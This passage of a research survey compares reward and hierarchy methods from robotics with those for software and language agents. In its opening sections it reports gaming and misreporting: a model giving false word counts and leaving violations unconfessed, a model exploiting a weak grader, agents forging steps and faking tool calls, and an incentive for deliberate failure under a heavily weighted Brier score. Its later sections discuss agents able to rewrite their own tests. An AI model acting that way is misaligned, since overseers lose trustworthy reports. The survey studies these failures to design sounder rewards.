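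OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one example, the model had to write a letter with sentences of alternating lengths. It labelled the sentences with false word counts, then admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording implies that this is a share of all cases, not just those with violations. If the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed.

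In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which lowered their true accuracy. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because a true account is usually easier to write than an invented one that has to fit the evidence.

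This was a small proof of concept, and OpenAI gives no separate results for long tasks with several stages. Most missed confessions happened because the model was confused about the instructions or hadn't noticed its mistake. Both problems could be more common on long tasks, especially if the prompt drops old observations, as it does in Peng and colleagues' system. An agent can't confess to skipping a step it no longer has any record of. AISI's poor results on multi-step tasks don't show whether training models to confess would work on such tasks, because AISI only questioned its models afterwards and did not train them to confess.

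### Scoring the agent's confidence

An agent that has to say "finished" or "not finished" can't report that it is unsure. A trainer could ask for a probability instead and score it with the Brier score, a measure developed for weather forecasts. If the agent reports a probability p that the task is finished, its loss is

(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the task is finished and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that the cup is clean, and that it is right to be 60% sure. If it reports 60%, its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it reports 100%, it loses nothing when the cup is clean and 1 when it isn't, for an expected loss of 0.40.

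The same holds at any level of confidence. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent can't change the second part by what it reports, and the first part is smallest when p = q. Squaring the error matters because if the loss were just the distance between p and y, an agent with q = 60% would expect to lose 0.48 by reporting 60% and only 0.40 by reporting 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate.

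The agent can reduce the second part by gathering more information. If it looks at the cup before reporting, it will know the answer, and its expected loss will fall from 0.24 to zero. The Brier score therefore also rewards checking, as long as the penalty for the extra turn is less than 0.24.

Giving the Brier score too much weight can make it worthwhile for an agent to fail on purpose. Suppose a finished task earns 1 point and the trainer subtracts w times the Brier loss. An agent that succeeds with probability q and reports honestly earns q − wq(1 − q) on average. If w is 2 and the agent has a 40% chance of success, it earns 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08. It would do better to fail deliberately and report a probability of zero, which earns 0. Keeping w at 1 or below removes this incentive, because a higher chance of success then always earns more.

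This method needs a reliable check of whether the task is finished, as does a reward for changes of state. Here it is only a proposal for agents on multi-stage tasks, since none of these studies trained an agent on its Brier score. The agent would also have to give a separate probability for each stage to show which part of the task it is unsure about.

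## Where methods from robotics fail to transfer

Researchers developed distance rewards and staged reward models largely for robots, whose tasks involve physical positions, visible stages and evidence the robot can't rewrite. Four assumptions that hold fairly well for robots become doubtful for software agents, but experiments have directly tested only some of these failures.

### A small distance can be the whole task

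HIRO rewards its worker for reducing the distance to a target position. If a walking robot is three metres from its target, moving half a metre towards it is real progress. Distance can be a poor measure of progress for an agent fixing a program, because the program may need only one character changed, and most or all of the work may be finding that character.

Suppose a file of 2,000 characters contains one wrong character, and a trainer scores the agent by how closely the file matches the correct version. An agent that does nothing scores 0.9995. An agent that fixes the bug and also renames a variable, which changes 200 characters, scores about 0.9 even though its program works.

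In the benchmark from *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), 50.2% of the 400 reference repairs change a single token, and 98.0% change at most four. Each task has one or two artificially inserted bugs, so these figures don't show the size of bugs in ordinary software.

An agent can still learn something from textual distance. In *SWE-RL* (2025), a Llama 3 model learned to repair code by proposing patches, which the trainer compared with reference patches. Rewarding similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 led to better repairs than giving 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. But exact matching is a weak baseline, because the model almost never reproduced the reference patch and so received almost no reward.

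*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a reward based on the textual similarity between the model's patch and the human one gave unreliable guidance when that similarity was below 0.5. A weak agent's patches are likely to fall in that range. A language model's judgement of similarity didn't have this problem and led to better repairs. Other learned measures may do worse. According to *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026), earlier work by Naik found only a weak correlation between the similarity of two programs' embeddings (numerical summaries of their text) and whether the code runs correctly.

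Researchers have measured this failure, at least for code repair. The usual remedy is to run the code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends relying mainly on execution where available and using similarity only for shaping. *BoostAPR* (2026) gives partial credit for a patch that can be applied and for the share of tests it passes, which is a more meaningful measure of distance to the goal than similarity. Even so, a one-character bug can make every test fail, so the score stays low until the agent fixes the bug and then jumps.

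*QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) uses textual distance for a different purpose, to penalise repairs that make large changes to the buggy program. The penalty applies only to correct repairs, and only once enough of the model's attempts succeed, so an agent can't earn a reward by leaving the bug alone.

Distance can also be misleading in robotics. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which a robot arm presses buttons to solve Lights Out, a puzzle where each button also switches its neighbours. A board with few lights on may be many presses from the solution. Because the buttons are either on or off, the high-level policy can't improve a subgoal by adjusting it slightly, so it samples several subgoals and picks the one with the highest learned value. The difficulty comes from abrupt changes of state, which are more common in software but not unique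 to it.

### Stages that don't stay finished

SARM2 describes robot tasks with a small vocabulary of action primitives, such as "fold". Chen and colleagues chose this approach after finding, in more than 10,000 hours of annotated recordings, that the same few primitives recur across tasks with different objects and scenes. Software work may also have a small vocabulary of actions, such as searching, editing and running a command, but these may be less useful for measuring progress. If a robot is folding a shirt, we can tell a good deal about how far it has got, whereas an agent may edit files at any stage of a repair.

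The order of stages is also less certain for AI agents than for robots. In Grana (Cao and colleagues), the user provides the order of the subtasks, and RoboLongR (Chen and colleagues) learns the order from demonstrations. In both cases, a robot usually moves forward through the stages unless something goes wrong.

Useful steps in debugging often send an agent back to an earlier stage. Suppose a coding agent has to reproduce a fault, find its cause, fix it and test the fix. With Grana's equal shares, the agent scores 0.75 after writing a fix. If the test then shows that the agent had the wrong cause, an accurate stage model returns to "find the cause" and the score drops to 0.25. Weighting each action by the progress it made, as SARM does, would exclude running the test from the training data, even though it was the agent's most useful action.

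A model that scores finished recordings could use the later test result to avoid giving credit for the wrong diagnosis. That would correct the labels in this example, but not in a research project where a failed experiment changes the question and therefore the list of stages.

Some methods for language agents also assume forward movement. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) compares each step of a failed run with the steps of a reference run. A step earns credit only if it is similar enough to a reference step that lies beyond every step already credited. The credit is

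(M − λ) / (1 − λ)

where M is the similarity and λ is a baseline. If M is 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the step earns 0.8. Raw similarity would reward retries and repeated navigation, which resemble the reference without advancing the task. The forward-only rule prevents this, but an agent that returns to correct its diagnosis earns nothing if its wrong diagnosis has already used up the matching step.

The claim that software stages are less orderly is still an inference from how debugging works. Researchers could test it by annotating recorded repairs, as Chen and colleagues annotated robot tasks, and counting how often agents return to an earlier stage or redefine one.

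### Evidence that the agent can write

A robot can accidentally produce misleading video, for example by closing an empty drawer, but it normally can't edit the video. A software agent often has permission to change the files, tests and logs used to check whether it has finished.

Agents sometimes use that permission. Skipped and forged steps were the most common kind of exploit in Thaman's benchmark, and METR found faked tool calls in the records of the Hugging Face attack. None of these studies measured how often robots deceive their cameras, so they don't show whether the problem is more common in software.

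Designers can restore some of the camera's independence by keeping the evidence where the agent can't change it. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), an agent can search and edit a software project and run the tests already in it. The trainer grades its patch with two other sets of tests, one for the problem the agent had to fix and one for working features that the patch must not break. Neither set is in the agent's copy of the project, so rewriting the tests it can see doesn't change its grade.

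Hidden tests are harder to provide for intermediate stages than for the finished task. For example, when an agent has to reproduce a bug, the natural evidence that it succeeded is a test or log it produced itself. Rewards for these stages can therefore depend on weaker evidence than the final reward, unless the trainer reruns the agent's test on a clean copy of the project and confirms that it fails for the right reason.

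### Choosing recordings and training on the score

SARM mainly uses its score to weight recordings that people have already made, so a flaw in the score can't lead the robot to new behaviour that exploits it. In online training, the agent keeps producing new behaviour, and any behaviour that the score rates too highly becomes more common.

Suppose a scorer badly overrates one response in 1,000. When an agent picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses, there is about a 1.6% chance that at least one of them is badly overrated, and picking that response doesn't make it more likely next time. A training run with 164,000 scored responses would include about 164 badly overrated ones, and each would make similar responses more likely.

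Using a learned score only for selection isn't always safe, because a wider search puts more optimization pressure on the score. On WebShop, Xi and colleagues found that widening a search guided by an outcome reward model lowered success. Online training also doesn't always make a learned score unreliable. SARM2's score worked well as a reward for the robot's own attempts, although those experiments were short and discouraged large changes to the policy.

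*SWE-RM* (2025) tests a learned score for coding agents that is computed without running code. Training on this score alone brought faster progress at first but weaker results later, probably because of errors in the score. This pattern is consistent with reward hacking but doesn't establish it. Training on both the score and test results gave a success rate of 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for test results alone. On other benchmarks, training on the score alone worked about as well as training on test results alone.

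There are good reasons to expect this difference in pressure, and Choudhury's household agent shows what too much pressure can do. But none of these experiments changed only how a score was used while keeping the task, data and scorer fixed, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Why hierarchy helped simulated robots

A hierarchy can also help a robot for reasons that don't apply to a language model. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang et al., 2019) tested four possible reasons on simulated ant robots. The top level makes fewer decisions, which could make learning easier or exploration more persistent. It also chooses meaningful goals, such as positions, instead of forces at the joints, and this too could help learning or exploration.

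The ant had to walk through a maze, push a block aside, or push a block to a target in one of two settings. Hierarchical agents, including HIRO, did well on these tasks, while non-hierarchical agents made almost no progress. Each result is an average over five training runs.

HIRO's manager normally sets a new goal every ten steps, both when collecting experience and when learning from it. Nachum and colleagues varied these two intervals separately. For learning, any interval longer than one step was enough, and longer ones brought no consistent benefit. For exploration, longer intervals tended to help on three of the four tasks, but even an agent that set a new goal at every step made some progress. How long each goal lasts therefore couldn't explain all of hierarchy's advantage.

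The next experiment trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. This agent got 70% of its training data from its own attempts and 30% from HIRO's, so the hierarchical agent did much of the exploring for it. The shadow agent learned to perform about as well as HIRO, except in the maze, where it did slightly worse.

The flat agent with exploration help did need multi-step returns, which add up the rewards from several steps before relying on a value estimate. The backup for an option uses the same calculation, but multi-step returns don't require options. Three steps worked best. A flat agent with multi-step returns but no help with exploration still failed.

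Finally, Nachum and colleagues removed the hierarchy. In one method, the system chose between two flat agents at regular intervals, picking one trained on the task reward with probability 0.8 and one that practised reaching random positions with probability 0.2. Both agents learned from all the experience. In the other method, the system switched at random between five flat agents, all trained on the task reward. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. The first fell short on pushing a block through a maze, and the second on pushing a block aside.

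Both methods keep one agent in control for several steps, which helps it get further from where it started. An agent that takes 100 one-metre steps in independent random directions typically ends up about 10 metres away. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it typically ends up about 32 metres away.

These results suggest that most of the benefit on these tasks came from exploration, but they don't show that this is true of hierarchies in general. Nachum and colleagues gave the agents position goals in advance, used one type of robot, and didn't test whether a hierarchy helps an agent reuse skills in new tasks. They also found that using a separate network for each policy consistently worked better than sharing one, so the flat methods kept some of the structure of a hierarchy.

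### Hierarchy without exploration

A hierarchy seems to help with more than exploration, because it can also help an agent that learns offline and so can't explore. In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, Zhou and Kao (2025) report that HIQL, an offline hierarchical method, reached 90% success with an ant robot in a large maze, compared with 16% for a flat method that learned values in a similar way.

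Part of the reason is that distant goals make actions hard to compare. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the goal is 10 steps away, wasting one step lowers the return from 0.904 to 0.895, a difference of 0.009. If it is 1,000 steps away, the difference is about 0.0000004, which even a small error in the value estimates would hide. A subgoal 10 steps away makes the difference large enough to detect again.

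Zhou and Kao tested this explanation by using subgoals only to calculate advantages for a flat policy. Success rose to 55%, well short of HIQL's 90%. They found that HIQL also benefits from training its worker to reach states that came soon after the current one in the recordings. A recorded action is much more likely to be a good way to reach one of those states than to reach a distant goal.

Their own method, SAW, uses both advantages to train a flat policy, which learns from subgoals but needs no manager once trained. SAW first trains a policy to reach nearby subgoals, then trains a second policy to choose similar actions given only the final goal, with more weight on subgoals that bring the agent closer to that goal. With a humanoid robot in the largest maze, SAW succeeded 35% of the time and HIQL 12%.

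Park and colleagues tested whether more data could make such methods unnecessary. They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each of four difficult tasks: rearranging eight cubes, two button puzzles, and the largest humanoid maze. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all of these tasks, and none made any progress on the cubes. Increasing one method's network to 591 million parameters didn't solve the problem either.

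They attribute this to two effects of a long horizon. One is that when an agent learns the value of each state from its estimate for the next, errors pass backwards and accumulate. If every update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, a chain of 512 one-step updates would accumulate an error of 5.12. With 64-step returns, the same chain needs only eight updates, so the error would be 0.08.

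To test this, they built a "combination lock" in which choosing the wrong one of two actions in any state returned the agent to the start. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, performance fell faster with one-step updates than with 64-step updates. The errors also grew with distance from the goal, as the explanation predicts. Tuning the one-step method helped little.

The other effect is on the policy: even with perfect values, one network has to learn which joint movement suits each combination of current state and distant goal. A two-level policy can first choose a nearby subgoal, then a movement toward it. Longer returns and two-level policies helped on different tasks, and only SHARSA, which combines them, made meaningful progress on all four.

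SHARSA didn't master all the tasks, even with a billion steps. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the agents received exact positions instead of images and the data covered the necessary behaviour well. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that shortening the horizon can remove the information needed to identify the best policy. In Dietterich's two-door maze, for example, a learner that judges a route only as far as the door can't tell which door is better.

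Hierarchy can also help an agent plan with a learned world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a hierarchical planner with 94 million parameters solved 61% of the longer versions of a block-pushing task. Flat planners with 44 and 98 million parameters solved 17% and 15%, so the gain didn't come from having more parameters.

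Both the 2019 and 2025 results show that multi-step returns matter. Unlike the 2019 results, the 2025 results also show that a hierarchy can have benefits beyond those returns and better exploration, at least when an agent must learn to reach distant goals from fixed data.

### What this means for pretrained language models

A simulated ant begins training with almost random joint movements, while a language model already has relevant knowledge, such as that cups are often in cabinets and need washing at a sink. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that such knowledge greatly improves exploration. Peng and colleagues' small model could complete a few household chores before any training, so it had some successes to learn from. On such tasks, a hierarchy probably helps exploration less than it did for the ant.

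Pretraining doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* examined sequence models trained to predict the actions of agents visiting coloured locations in order. In a grid world, a simple classifier could identify the current subgoal from the model's internal signals, even though the training data had no subgoal labels. The researchers added a controller for each subgoal and switched the controllers on in the right order, which let the models complete longer courses with new combinations of subgoals. Ordinary reinforcement learning still failed on some tasks of this kind.

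A pretrained model can therefore represent useful subgoals without using them to explore. The experiment used grid worlds and a simulated ant, not language, so it is only suggestive evidence about language models. In their survey of reinforcement learning for language models, Yang and colleagues also cite evidence that this training can produce hierarchical structure that no designer built in.

A version of the shadow experiment would help explain why HiPER outperforms flat language-model agents. A researcher could train a flat agent partly on runs collected by HiPER and measure how much of HiPER's lead disappears. If most of it disappeared, better exploration would be the likely cause, but if little did, the format or HiPER's credit assignment would be more likely.

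Park and colleagues' argument about value estimates applies more to some methods of training language models than to others. GRPO uses the final reward directly and has no chain of value estimates, so it can't accumulate errors in this way. HiPER uses such estimates, but its household episodes last at most 50 turns. The problem could be more serious if a trainer treated each token as an action, because a long software task can take more than 100,000 tokens.

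Park and colleagues' argument about policies transfers more naturally. They compare a two-level policy to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer. An agent that writes "clean the cup" before choosing a command does something similar. They don't test the analogy.

### New tasks, new bodies and longer chores

Methods from robotics don't always transfer well between robots either. General-purpose reward models don't need new labels for every task, as SARM does, but they are less accurate. On five common tasks, the general models that Chen and colleagues tested had errors four to six times as large as SARM2's, mainly because they overestimated progress. SARM2 did benefit from broader training, as adding five unusual tasks reduced its average squared error on the common ones from 0.010 to 0.006.

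Changing the robot's body can change which method works best. The table shows Zhou and Kao's success rates in the largest maze for a simple moving point, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. QRL is a flat method that learns a measure of distance between states.

| Method | Point | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRL | 68% | 14% | 1% |
| HIQL | 46% | 65% | 12% |
| SAW | 68% | 73% | 35% |

Each agent trained only on data from its own body, so these figures measure whether a method works across different bodies, not whether one robot can reuse another's skills. QRL did as well as SAW for the point but was nearly useless for the humanoid. When the ant received images instead of exact measurements, HIQL's success fell from 65% to 6%, and SAW's from 73% to 10%. Zhou and Kao traced these drops to value learning, which failed for both methods.

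Success on short tasks is also a poor guide to success on longer versions. SAW succeeded 72% of the time when moving one cube to its target, 40% with two cubes, and 4% with three. Park and colleagues found that standard methods could solve their tasks with fewer objects but not with eight cubes.

Grana's results are more encouraging for reward models. Cao and colleagues tested whether its early training on mostly short tasks helped with two long assembly tasks. This training reduced errors on both, whether the researchers adapted Grana with 15 or 100 labelled recordings, although each long task still needed some labels of its own.

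### What carried over

A limited search found no experiment that applied the same method to robots and software agents under matched conditions. The evidence for transfer comes from separate studies, so it is easier to tell that an idea still works for software agents than to tell how much of its benefit was lost.

The option is the clearest example of a method that transfers, and HiPER's written subgoals are a version of it. An option needs only a sequence of decisions, not a distance, a camera or a fixed set of stages. The preference for separate networks transferred less clearly, since Peng and colleagues use one model for switching, subgoals and actions. A pretrained model may already be able to do all three, whereas the ant's networks had to learn everything from scratch.

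The use of shorter histories also transferred from robotics. When Zhen and colleagues removed the hierarchy from their agent, its performance fell on new ScienceWorld tasks with every language model they tested. The version without a hierarchy summarised the entire run, while the full system summarised one subtask at a time. The benefit may therefore come more from information hiding than from choosing subgoals.

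Subgoals can also help without further training. *HiPlan* (2025) gives a language model a list of milestones and a hint for each step. Milestones alone brought modest improvements, while milestones with hints brought gains of 11 to 32 percentage points on ALFWorld and 9 to 11 on WebShop. Similarly, the manager in a feudal hierarchy needs a capable worker to carry out its subgoals.

Partial credit transferred where designers replaced the robot's measurements with ones suited to software. A coding agent can earn credit for the share of hidden tests it passes, just as a robot earns credit for the share of a shirt it has folded. Retrying is also easier in software, because a trainer can copy a project, return to an earlier decision and try another continuation, as E3-Orch does with its milestones. With SARM2's robot, a person must lay out the shorts again before every attempt.
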